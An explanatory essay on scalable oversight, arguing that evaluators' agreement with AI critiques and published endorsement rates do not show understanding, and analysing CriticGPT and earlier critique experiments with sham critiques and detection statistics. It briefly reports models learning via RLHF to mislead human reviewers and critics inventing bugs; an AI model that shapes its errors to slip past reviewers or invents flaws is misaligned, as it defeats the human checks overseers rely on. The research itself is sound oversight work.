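# Why agreeing with an AI critique does not show that the evaluator understood it

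## What it means to understand a flaw that an AI has pointed out

An AI critic is an AI system that writes critiques of a piece of work, usually the output of another AI system. Each critique claims that the work has a particular flaw and normally gives a reason. A person, the evaluator, judges whether the critique is right and records a verdict, often with a single click. Developers use these verdicts to train AI systems and to check their work. But evaluators can agree with a critique without understanding the flaw, and the usual records of human review do not show whether they did.

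### Why evaluators need help

Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers fit a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Other training methods rely on people less directly, but oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement" (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*).

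That judgement is often poor when the work is hard. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a series of short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent, and the instructions warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program. They fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). The seven who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of theirs, more than the rest. Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses.

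Training on human ratings can make the remaining errors harder to see. Training tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch, because they reduce the model's reward, but nothing pushes against the errors that reviewers overlook. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the surviving errors will therefore resemble the ones people do not spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides experimental support. After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, though the answers were barely more correct, and people's error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

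In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) motivated the use of AI critics by observing that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. An evaluator who would have missed a faulty line gets a comment on it, and only has to decide whether the comment is right.

AI critique is already used in everyday software development. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI reviewer checked every proposed code change inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day outside it. As signs of success, they reported that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive and that the code's author made a change after 52.7% of comments, often with an AI system's help. They also warned that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

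Verifying a flaw is easier than finding one, but this helps only a person who does verify it. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help, neither of which was a critic in the sense used here. In one, the AI split a question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Human raters, taken in groups of three, were 64.5% accurate overall with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. On the questions that an AI model got wrong on its own, where human corrections are most valuable, they were 21.8% accurate with the help and 36.2% without it. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference, but the results show that higher overall accuracy can accompany fewer useful corrections.

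Such judgements can also shape later systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which one AI system helps people evaluate a more capable successor, which then helps them evaluate the next. An error in an AI-assisted judgement therefore carries forward into the next system's training. The paper left open whether such errors grow or die out along the chain, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists preventing their build-up among the method's main challenges.

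### One flaw in one line of Python

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper on training critics, contains a small example that shows what there is to understand in a critique. A user wants a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. The original answer builds each inner list separately. Someone then plants a flaw by replacing that code with the shorter `[[]] * n`. The critique objects that this creates several references to one list, and adds, "If you edit any element, all lists will be mutated."

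Square brackets make a list in Python, so `[[]]` is a list whose only item is an empty list. Multiply it by 3 and Python displays the result as `[[], [], []]`, in which all three items are the same empty list. This happens because a Python list holds references to its items, which work roughly like addresses, and multiplication repeats the reference without copying the item. D'Aprano (2021), in *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*, explained this to a programmer who had reported the behaviour as a bug in Python.

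Nothing looks wrong until the program changes something:

```python
rows = [[]] * 3
rows[0].append(7)
print(rows)        # [[7], [7], [7]]
```

The second line adds 7 to the end of the first inner list. The second and third inner lists are that same list, so the 7 appears in all three places. The correct version, `[[] for _ in range(3)]`, makes a new empty list on each of three passes, so the same edit gives `[[7], [], []]`. Many people expect that result from the faulty version too. *python list of empty list pitfall* (2020), a blog post, gives a first-hand example, and the official Python documentation notes that the behaviour "often haunts new Python programmers".

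The expression `[0] * 3` makes a list of three zeros. It also repeats a reference to a single object, the number zero, but this is safe because a program cannot alter a number in place. To change the first entry, the program has to put a different number in that position, and the other two positions still refer to zero. Lundh (2006) explained the difference to a programmer on a mailing list, in *Nested Lists Assignment Problem*, as replacing an item versus modifying it.

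Lundh's distinction also applies to inner lists, and it shows that the critique is loosely worded. The command `rows[0] = [7]` puts a new list in the first position. Run on the original faulty `rows`, it gives `[[7], [], []]` and leaves the other two positions unchanged. So the warning about editing "any element" applies to changes made inside the shared list, but not to replacing one inner list with another. The flaw occurs because the positions share one object and the program modifies that object in place. The critique is right about this code, but a reader who goes only by its wording will understand that the object is shared and have only a vague idea of the role of in-place modification.

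### Five states behind one click

Suppose an evaluator reads the critique and clicks "agree". Saunders and colleagues collected roughly this kind of verdict, a yes or no on whether a critique was valid and helpful. An evaluator who clicks "agree" could be in any of at least five states of mind.

The least demanding response is endorsement alone, which means recording the critique as valid. An evaluator may do this to clear a queue, or may treat the critique as true for the purposes of the job without holding a firm view about it. Philosophers call this second attitude acceptance and distinguish it from belief.

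The next step is belief, where the evaluator actually thinks the line is faulty. This takes no knowledge of Python, since a person who has never written a program can believe the critique because the critic has a good reputation, and will be right.

An evaluator may also be able to explain that the expression makes *n* references to one list, so a change made through any of them shows up in all of them. The evaluator may understand this, or may only be repeating the critique, which already contains most of that explanation. Explaining something the critique left out, such as why the correct version avoids the problem, is better evidence of understanding.

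Predicting the program's output requires more understanding. If the program appends 7 to the first of the three lists, it prints `[[7], [7], [7]]`. The critique doesn't include this output, so the evaluator has to work it out from the idea of a shared list. Running the program would also give the answer, even to someone who doesn't understand why it is correct. The output is harder to predict if the program runs `rows[0] = [7]` instead. An evaluator who relies on the critique's wording will probably give the same answer, which would be wrong.

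The last state is the ability to tell a new harmful case from a harmless one. Consider `[{}] * n`, where `{}` is an empty dictionary, Python's structure for storing values under names. A program can edit a dictionary in place, so if it later adds an entry to the first dictionary, the entry appears in all of them. The sharing does no damage if the program only reads the dictionaries or replaces them whole, and it is always harmless in `[0] * n`. An evaluator who has learned only that "an empty list times *n* is bad" will miss the problem with the dictionaries, while one who has learned only that "multiplication makes shared references" will catch it but also wrongly object to the zeros.

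Real code can mix the two cases. The programming tutorial *Names and values* builds a game board by making a row of eight zeros, `[0] * 8`, and repeating that row eight times. Setting the top-left cell to 1 then changes the first cell of every row. Both steps use multiplication and create shared references, but only the second causes the bug. An evaluator who understands the original flaw should be able to explain why.

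Understanding a flaw means grasping why it is a flaw, well enough to explain it, predict its effects and recognise it in a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding in general a "protean concept", and philosophers dispute what it consists of. Several of them, however, tie understanding why something is so to similar abilities, such as explaining it and giving explanations in similar cases. Defining understanding this way is useful for studying human review because researchers can test for abilities.

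The record includes little of what an evaluator understands, as an imaginary example with five evaluators shows. All five have clicked "agree" on the critique of `[[]] * n`, and each then answers further questions.

| Evaluator's state | What is wrong with `[[]] * 3`? | Output after `rows[0].append(7)` | `[{}] * 3`, with a later edit to one dictionary | `[0] * 3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses only | No opinion | `[[7], [], []]` | Safe | Safe |
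| Believes the critique | "The critic found a bug in it" | `[[7], [], []]` | Safe | Safe |
| Can also restate the reason | "It makes several references to one list" | `[[7], [], []]` | Safe | Safe |
| Can also predict the output | "It makes several references to one list" | `[[7], [7], [7]]` | Faulty | Faulty |
| Comprehends the flaw | "All three are one list, and the program edits it in place" | `[[7], [7], [7]]` | Faulty | Safe |

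The rows are arranged as successive steps, but people need not go through them in order. A programmer might fully understand that the lists are shared and still click "disagree" because they noticed that nothing later in the program edits them. Whether an evaluator agrees with a critique therefore does not show whether they understood it.

The planted flaw was real, so all five evaluators gave the correct verdict, and a training set built from their verdicts would contain five good labels. The differences in their understanding matter when the critic is wrong. Suppose it attaches the same comment to `[0] * n`, with "number" in place of "list". The first half of the comment would be true, since the expression does repeat a reference to one number, but the second half would be false. The first three evaluators would have only a vague sense that the code looks fine, which they also had about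 the faulty code before they read the critique. The fourth would endorse the comment with some confidence. Only the fifth would have a reason to reject it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged this danger in their own critics, whose "hallucinated bugs" could lead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided.

The people who run a review process usually know only whether an evaluator clicked "agree". How much they can infer from the click about the other four states (belief, explanation, prediction and the recognition of new cases) depends on how often evaluators who lack those states click "agree" anyway. The click is good evidence of understanding if people who understand a flaw endorse the critique far more often than people who do not. If both groups endorse it equally often, the click is no evidence of understanding, however many clicks there are.

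## What an endorsement rate can and cannot show

Companies that deploy AI critics usually publish an endorsement rate (the share of critiques that evaluators endorse), or a similar figure, rather than individual verdicts. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces an AI code reviewer, reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings incorrect. This figure cannot separate the quality of the critic from the quality of the engineers' checking, though it seems to reflect well on both.

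### What goes into the rate

Let *p* be the share of critiques that are correct. Let *H* be the rate at which evaluators endorse correct critiques, and *F* the rate at which they endorse wrong ones. The endorsement rate *E* is then

*E* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

If a critic is right 80% of the time, and evaluators endorse 95% of its correct critiques and half of its wrong ones, the endorsement rate *E* is 86%. Correct critiques contribute 0.76 of that and wrong ones contribute 0.10.

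*E* alone is not enough to work out the other three numbers. Trębacz and colleagues reported that authors changed their code after 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-generated changes, but after only 46% of its comments on changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written alone. The comments on the agent's code may have been wrong more often (a lower *p*), or people may have ignored more of the good ones (a lower *H*). Either would be a problem, but the rate would also be lower if people had become better at dismissing bad comments (a lower *F*), which would be an improvement.

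When the critic is usually right, *F* has little effect on the overall endorsement rate. Wrong critiques make up only 1 − *p* of the total, so if *p* is 0.90, going from catching every wrong critique to catching none raises the rate by only ten percentage points. A perfect evaluator would endorse 90% of this critic's output, and so would someone who endorsed nine critiques in ten at random without reading them.

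If a share *p* of critiques is correct, any excess of the endorsement rate over *p* must come from endorsements of wrong critiques. If one in ten of the findings at Anthropic had been wrong, engineers who marked less than 1% incorrect must have let at least nine-tenths of the wrong ones stand. If only one in 200 had been wrong, they could have caught them all. The published figure is consistent with both cases. It also counts findings that engineers never looked at as endorsed, because nobody marked them incorrect.

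Other deployments use different measures. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites one in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. It notes that applying an edit, closing a discussion thread and establishing that the problem is fixed are distinct outcomes.

### Two reviewers who endorse 97%

In this invented example, two reviewers judge the same 1,000 critiques, 900 of which are correct. A verdict is right if the reviewer endorses a correct critique or rejects a wrong one.

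| | Correct critiques endorsed (of 900) | Wrong critiques endorsed (of 100) | Endorsement rate | Right verdicts | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 885 | 85 | 97% | 885 + 15 = 900 (90.0%) | 0.13 |
| Reviewer B | 900 | 70 | 97% | 900 + 30 = 930 (93.0%) | 0.30 |
| Endorsing everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 900 + 0 = 900 (90.0%) | 0 |

The last row is the critic-alone baseline, the accuracy of always following the critic. Reviewer A exactly matches it because, of the 30 critiques A rejected, 15 were wrong and 15 were correct. The organisation would be right just as often if it accepted every critique without A. B also rejected 30 critiques, but all 30 were wrong.

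B is in fact the best reviewer that a 97% endorsement rate allows here. There are only 900 correct critiques to endorse, so at least 70 of the 970 endorsements have to be false. The worst reviewer with the same rate would endorse all 100 wrong critiques and reject 30 correct ones, and would be right 87.0% of the time. So the same 97% is compatible with a reviewer who does three points worse than the critic alone and with one who does three points better. (Counting verdicts this way treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. Where a missed bug costs far more than a wasted half-hour, the costs need weighting.)

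Researchers have asked for this comparison in oversight generally. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge AI answers and concluded that such methods need to be tested against just deferring to the model.

People who decide for themselves when to accept an AI's advice can do worse than if they had always accepted it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, deepfakes, hotel reviews and other items with advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates imply that people ended up right in about 52% of the disagreements. The AI was right in about 62%, so people would have done better by always accepting its advice. These are averages over very different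 tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

### Discrimination

The last column of the table measures discrimination, *H* − *F*, which is how much more often an evaluator endorses correct critiques than wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one who endorses both kinds equally often, whether 97% of the time or 10%, and negative for one who endorses wrong critiques more often. Statisticians call it Youden's J, and Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used it to compare AI systems that review code in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

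Unlike *E*, *H* − *F* does not rise simply because an evaluator says yes more often. Reviewer A endorses nearly everything, while the people in Berger and colleagues' data adopted less than a third of the advice that contradicted them. Yet their values of *H* − *F* are nearly equal, at 0.13 for Reviewer A and 0.14 for the people in Berger and colleagues' data.

Reviewer A also shows that some discrimination may not be enough. A does favour correct critiques, but correct critiques outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong critique as a correct one before the rejections pay off. A rejects 15% of the wrong critiques and 1.67% of the correct ones, which is exactly nine times. In general, a reviewer beats the critic alone only if

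(1 − *F*) / (1 − *H*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is 4 for a critic that is correct 80% of the time and 99 for one that is correct 99% of the time. As critics improve, a reviewer needs sharper judgement to improve on their accuracy.

Psychologists often use a slightly different measure, taken from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well someone detects errors, from response bias, meaning how readily they report one. Sensitivity is usually written *d′* and equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. By this measure, reviewer A scores about 1.1 and the averages in Berger and colleagues give only about 0.4, because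 *d′* counts a gap near 0% or 100% as larger than the same gap in the middle of the scale. The two measures can therefore rank evaluators differently. Both require *F*, but *d′* also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, which *H* − *F* does not.

### Why estimating *F* takes sham critiques

A researcher can estimate *H* fairly easily by planting a flaw in a piece of work, showing evaluators a critique that correctly identifies it, and counting how many endorse the critique. *F* is harder to estimate because in ordinary work the evaluators are the ones who are supposed to find the wrong critiques, so nobody has labelled them in advance.

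Having experts check a sample raises the same problem, because an expert's verdict on a critique is also an endorsement, with its own *H* and *F*. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers judged each mistake flagged by an AI paper-checker to estimate how many were real. To estimate how many mistakes the tool missed, they planted 90 errors and used them as an answer key.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 86.2%, 83.7% and 81.9% of the criticisms from three AI reviewers correct. These figures are values of *E* for expert evaluators, although they would also be plausible values of *p* for a good critic. Where two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but much of that agreement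 could arise by chance because both experts rated most criticisms correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kim and colleagues preferred a statistic less sensitive to lopsided labels, which came to 0.82.

Solving the earlier formula for *p* shows how much hangs on the experts' own mistakes:

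*p* = (*E* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

Suppose experts endorse 95% of correct criticisms, and take the 86.2% figure as *E*. If they also endorse 30% of wrong criticisms, then 86% of all the criticisms are correct, but that share falls to 75% if they endorse 60% of wrong ones.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using sham critiques, which are plausible but wrong critiques that they write deliberately and mix in with the real ones. One sham might claim that `[0] * n` is unsafe because its entries share one number. The researchers know that each sham is wrong, so they can count every endorsement of one as a false endorsement, and the share of shams that an evaluator endorses estimates *F*. Using shams also makes the estimate more precise because it provides more wrong critiques. With 100 shams and a true *F* of 0.70, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. A random 100 critiques from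 a critic that is right 90% of the time would contain about ten wrong ones, so the margin would be about 28 points even if someone could identify them.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) applied the same logic to AI assessments of teaching videos. Twelve experienced teachers saw an AI system's scores and reasons and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. They warned the teachers that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the replacements. The teachers disagreed (a rating of 1 or 2) with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If ratings of 3 or higher count as endorsement, *H* is 0.90, *F* is 0.56 and *H* − *F* is 0.34. The teachers could partly distinguish correct assessments from planted errors, but they did not disagree with more than half of the errors.

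An estimate of *F* holds only for shams like the ones in the test. The teachers disagreed with 29% of the errors when Dong and colleagues planted scores two points away from the AI's original, and with 55% when the scores were four points away. Crude shams will therefore make evaluators look better than they are, unless the critic's real errors are equally crude. The proportion of shams may matter too, since people who see many bad critiques may become warier than they would be at work. Dong and colleagues altered at most three of the ten scores for each video, whereas in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students using AI writing suggestions, four of the eight suggestions were deliberately flawed.

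Researchers also need to check that a sham critique is actually wrong. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted errors as invalid. Shen and colleagues used strict automated tests to identify wrong code, but when they rechecked 90 of the labels, they changed 11.

All this takes time and skill. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe an easier alternative, a checklist that covers, for instance, whether the overseer has had suitable training. They warn that checklists can lead auditors to assume oversight is effective without establishing it, while tests of whether people detect bad outputs are expensive and may not carry over to other settings.

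### What one agreement says about comprehension

Even a reviewer's *H* and *F* describe verdicts, and a verdict is still some way from comprehension. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the distance measurable. Write *U* for "this evaluator understands the flaw". After the evaluator agrees with a correct critique,

P(*U* | agrees) = P(agrees | *U*) P(*U*) / [P(agrees | *U*) P(*U*) + P(agrees | not *U*) P(not *U*)]

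In a hypothetical group of 100 evaluators, 40 understand the flaw, so the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator understands it is 0.40. Of those 40, 95% (38 people) agree with the critique. Of the 60 who do not understand the flaw, 80% (48 people) agree anyway. So 86 people agree, and the probability that a person who agreed understands the flaw is 38/86, or 0.44, which is four percentage points higher than the probability for the whole group.

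Now suppose that only 20% of the people who do not understand agree. That makes 12 people instead of 48, so the probability that someone who agrees also understands becomes 38/50, or 0.76, even though the people who understand agree at the same rate as before. In the first case, the probability would have risen only to 0.45 even if all 40 people who understand had agreed.

Agreement is evidence that an evaluator understood a critique only if they would have disagreed without understanding it. When a critique is fluent and comes from a critic known to be good, an evaluator who did not follow it would probably click "agree" anyway.

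Repeated agreement adds little evidence. Suppose the same evaluator agrees with ten correct critiques of the same kind of flaw. These agreements are not independent, because a person who agrees out of habit the first time will probably do so the other nine times. Even if they were independent, they would raise the probability in the first case from 0.40 to 0.79, about the same as after a single agreement in the second case.

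The form of the question matters more. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one with an injected flaw, and chose the sounder design. They were told the flaw only after choosing, and then judged whether it was valid. The purpose was to check the flaws, not the reviewers, but the first question would be a much better test of understanding than the second. Someone guessing between the designs will choose correctly about half the time, so with the figures used above (40 in 100 understand, and 95% of those choose correctly), a correct choice would raise the probability of understanding from 0.40 to 0.56. Someone who has been shown the flaw can agree with it without understanding it or having to guess correctly.

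Sham critiques also help here, because endorsing them is easy but wrong. Suppose that, of 100 evaluators, the 60 who don't understand the matter endorse a sham 80% of the time, as they do a correct critique, while the 40 who understand it endorse the sham 10% of the time. Then 12 of the first group and 36 of the second reject the sham, so someone who rejects it understands the matter with probability 0.75.

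### Telling right from wrong without understanding

That last calculation assumed that people who lack understanding usually accept sham critiques. They may instead reject them, because people can sometimes tell that a critique is wrong from something other than its content.

Suppose 80 of a critic's 100 wrong critiques run to more than 150 words, but only 18 of its 900 correct ones do. An evaluator who knows no Python notices that long critiques are usually wrong and rejects every critique over 150 words. The evaluator then endorses 98% of the correct critiques and 20% of the wrong ones. *H* − *F* is 0.78, far above reviewer B's 0.30, and 96.2% of the verdicts are right. The evaluator adds value over the critic alone but could not explain a single flaw. A hedging tone, or a rule of thumb such as "it is usually wrong about dates", would work as well as length.

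Such a skill lasts only as long as the cue. If an update to the critic makes its wrong critiques as brief as its correct ones, the same rule endorses 98% of both. Discrimination then falls to zero, but the endorsement rate gives no warning because it rises from 90.2% to 98%. Researchers can guard against this in a test by matching shams to real critiques in length and tone, though this removes only the cues they have thought of.

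A more direct check is to ask the evaluator what is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. When the models correctly rejected a bad recommendation, they also named the requirement it broke 98% of the time. The task was easy because the models were always shown the evidence against each bad recommendation. Shen and colleagues checked AI code reviewers in a similar way and found that most rejections of wrong code named the defect that the tests had exposed.

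The same question reveals less when a person endorses a correct critique, because the critique has already supplied the answer. A sham critique doesn't explain why it is wrong, so an evaluator who rejects the complaint about `[0] * n` has to find the reason elsewhere. The answer "a program can't change a number in place" addresses the error in the complaint, while "it went on a bit" addresses only its length.

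## How experiments with AI critiques have counted agreement

The researchers who first tested AI critics on a large scale counted the critiques that people adopted, the known flaws that those critiques covered, and the ratings that people lowered after reading them. They did not ask people to explain why a critique was right or wrong. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), both at OpenAI, set this pattern. The AI critics they tested are now obsolete, but later studies still use many of their measures.

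### One click to adopt a critique

Saunders and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. One summary in the paper describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

The evaluators were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each saw a passage and a summary, and had to write as many different critiques of the summary as possible, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Half worked unaided. The other half also saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with a "helpfulness" score. They could copy any of these critiques into their own list with a click and then edit them.

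The score was the model's estimate of the probability that a person would call the critique valid and helpful. The model had learned this from the verdicts of the same pool of contractors. Evaluators therefore saw an estimate of how likely their colleagues were to endorse a critique before they judged it themselves. The experiment did not separate the effect of the scores from that of the critiques.

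Evaluators with AI help recorded about 50% more critiques than those without it. Most of the critiques they recorded were the model's, adopted with the button. The number they adopted was about equal to the total that unaided evaluators wrote, which implies that evaluators with help wrote only about half as many critiques of their own. This need not be a loss, since they did not have to type out critiques that were already on the screen. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted and left the rest in the model's words.

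The count also depended on how many critiques evaluators saw. In an earlier version of the experiment, they recorded 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four from the model and 1.31 when they saw eight. Most of the additional critiques were of minor flaws, though evaluators recorded more major and critical flaws too. Evaluators with help also gave the model's own summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without help, and criticised 78% of them rather than 54%.

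One would expect these results if the model had pointed out real flaws that people would have missed, but also if people had accepted plausible complaints about good summaries. Saunders and colleagues worried that evaluators given so many critiques were "occasionally erring and accepting critiques that are not truly valid".

### Checking for the intended flaw

The researchers used summaries that contractors had written to be misleading. Each summary contained a serious flaw that was meant to be hard to spot, and its writer had recorded what the flaw was. The writers then read the critiques that other evaluators had recorded, checked whether any covered the intended flaw, and judged whether each critique was valid.

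| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is the paper's best evidence that the critiques helped. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. Evaluators could not have produced the rise by adopting nonsensical critiques, because only a critique that covered the known flaw counted. But they could have produced it by adopting every critique, since someone who clicks on all eight is counted as finding the intended flaw whenever the model has found it.

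The validity judgements are therefore just as important. Saunders and colleagues reported that the valid share of critiques barely changed, but a steady share of a larger total means more invalid critiques. For evaluators who had the model's help, if 0.96 valid critiques per summary make up 71% of the total, the total is 0.96 / 0.71 = 1.35, of which 0.39 are invalid. The same calculation for unaided evaluators gives a total of 0.85, of which 0.23 are invalid. The model's help added about 0.34 valid critiques and about 0.16 invalid ones per summary, so roughly one in three of the extra critiques was invalid.

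Even these judgements rest partly on endorsement. A writer knew for certain what the intended flaw was, but had to assess critiques of anything else much as any evaluator would. When the researchers asked people to compare critiques for helpfulness, two people agreed only about 75% of the time.

The check also covered only the misleading summaries, all of which had a real flaw to find. There was no answer key for the honest or model-written summaries. A critic that must criticize a good summary has fewer real flaws to point out, so the share of valid critiques may have been lower in those two groups. Yet OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a public announcement of the results, reported that people with help found "50% more flaws" in model-written summaries, when the 50% increase was in the number of critiques they recorded.

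An appendix describes an attempt to measure accuracy more directly. The researchers asked people to compare answers, treated the combined judgement of five people as correct, and tested whether critiques brought a single person's judgement closer to it. Human-written critiques did, but model-written critiques produced only small gains, within the range of chance. The researchers dropped the design because detecting any effect took so much more work. This is weak evidence against the critiques, but it shows that a large rise in recorded critiques can occur with little or no measurable gain in correct judgements.

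### Planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model to critique computer code rather than summaries. Much of the work used planted flaws, such as the `[[]] * n` bug described earlier. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described it as if they had caught it in a review. The contractor also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which encouraged subtler bugs. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code with the description of the bug in front of them.

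The researchers gave several reasons for doing this. Many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw, so critiques of them teach a critic little. Preferences between critiques partly reflect style, and people may overlook an important problem if every critique misses it too. Contractors may also struggle to tell whether a critique is correct when it makes an obscure claim.

One of the paper's samples, a short encryption program with comments from CriticGPT, shows how obscure a claim can be. One comment warns that the program loads a library under a name that an older, insecure library also uses. Another warns that the program discards a tag that would reveal whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment on this program describes a bug that does not exist, but they do not identify it. The two warnings are worded with equal confidence, and a programmer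 who had never used the library would find it hard to choose between them.

Planting a bug removes much of this difficulty, because the rater only has to decide whether the critique describes the same bug as the reference description, not whether a claim about the code is true. Contractors agreed with each other more often on this question than on whether a critique had invented a problem. But this question also takes less understanding to answer. If the description mentions "multiple references to the same list" and the critique mentions "several references to one list", a person who knows no Python can see that they match.

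By this measure, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. This is good evidence about the critics because the bugs were real and somebody knew where they were. The researchers cautioned that planted bugs differ from the mistakes AI systems make on their own, and tend to be more severe and harder for people to find.

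The researchers also studied more natural mistakes, using answers in which an earlier contractor had already found a bug. Raters who did not know which critiques came from the AI preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time. Style can influence such preferences. Raters were also comparing one critique with another, so the figure does not show how many of the preferred critiques were correct.

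### Invented bugs that people left in

In another condition, contractors wrote reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited or added to them. A comment stayed in the review unless somebody removed it, so a person could endorse it by doing nothing, whereas adopting a critique in the experiment with summaries had taken a click.

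Reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT contained invented bugs less often than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more often than reviews by people working alone. So people had read some of the bugs CriticGPT invented and left them in.

The reduction does not by itself show that people could recognise invented problems, because raters recorded whether a review contained at least one, and shorter reviews have fewer chances to contain one. If a review has four comments, each with an independent 10% chance of describing an invented problem, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Deleting a comment at random lowers that chance to 27%.

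Random deletion would also have removed comments about real bugs, though, and the joint reviews remained about as comprehensive as the critic's own. For a given level of comprehensiveness, people working with the critic produced fewer spurious complaints than the critic did alone. So the contractors could to some extent tell good comments from bad ones. The results don't show whether they did this by reasoning about the code, running it, or learning what kinds of complaint the critic tended to exaggerate.

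Raters preferred reviews written jointly by people and CriticGPT to those of unaided people 60% of the time. They preferred reviews by CriticGPT alone to those of unaided people slightly more often, so the human contribution is hard to see in overall preferences.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of it was not code, so it fell outside the area the critic was trained for. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

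The critic probably exposed serious flaws in some of the additional 18% of answers, but not necessarily in all of them. Contractors had missed planted bugs that the critic found, and two people working unaided can both overlook the same problem.

But the two percentages describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only the answers in which the critic claimed to find a problem, and those may have been worse than average. In an extreme case, the critic might have flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second contractor would have marked down without a critique. The unaided rate among the flagged answers would then also be 24%, and the critiques would have changed nothing. If the critic had flagged half of the answers, selection could explain a rate of at most 12%.

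Persuasion could account for much of the rest. Let *q* be the share of flagged answers that have the serious flaw the critique describes. *H* and *F* are again the endorsement rates for correct and wrong critiques. If contractors mark down an answer whenever they endorse the critique, then

*qH* + (1 − *q*)*F* = 0.24

With *H* at 0.95, about 25% of the flagged answers must have had the flaw if contractors rejected every wrong critique. If only 6% had it, contractors would have produced the same result by endorsing about 19% of the wrong critiques. That error rate is plausible, and Berger and colleagues found a similar one for wrong AI advice.

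Both extremes fit the published figures equally well. The researchers could have narrowed the range by showing some contractors sham critiques of the same answers and counting how many of the answers those contractors marked down. Having other contractors re-rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques would also have helped, by providing a fairer baseline.

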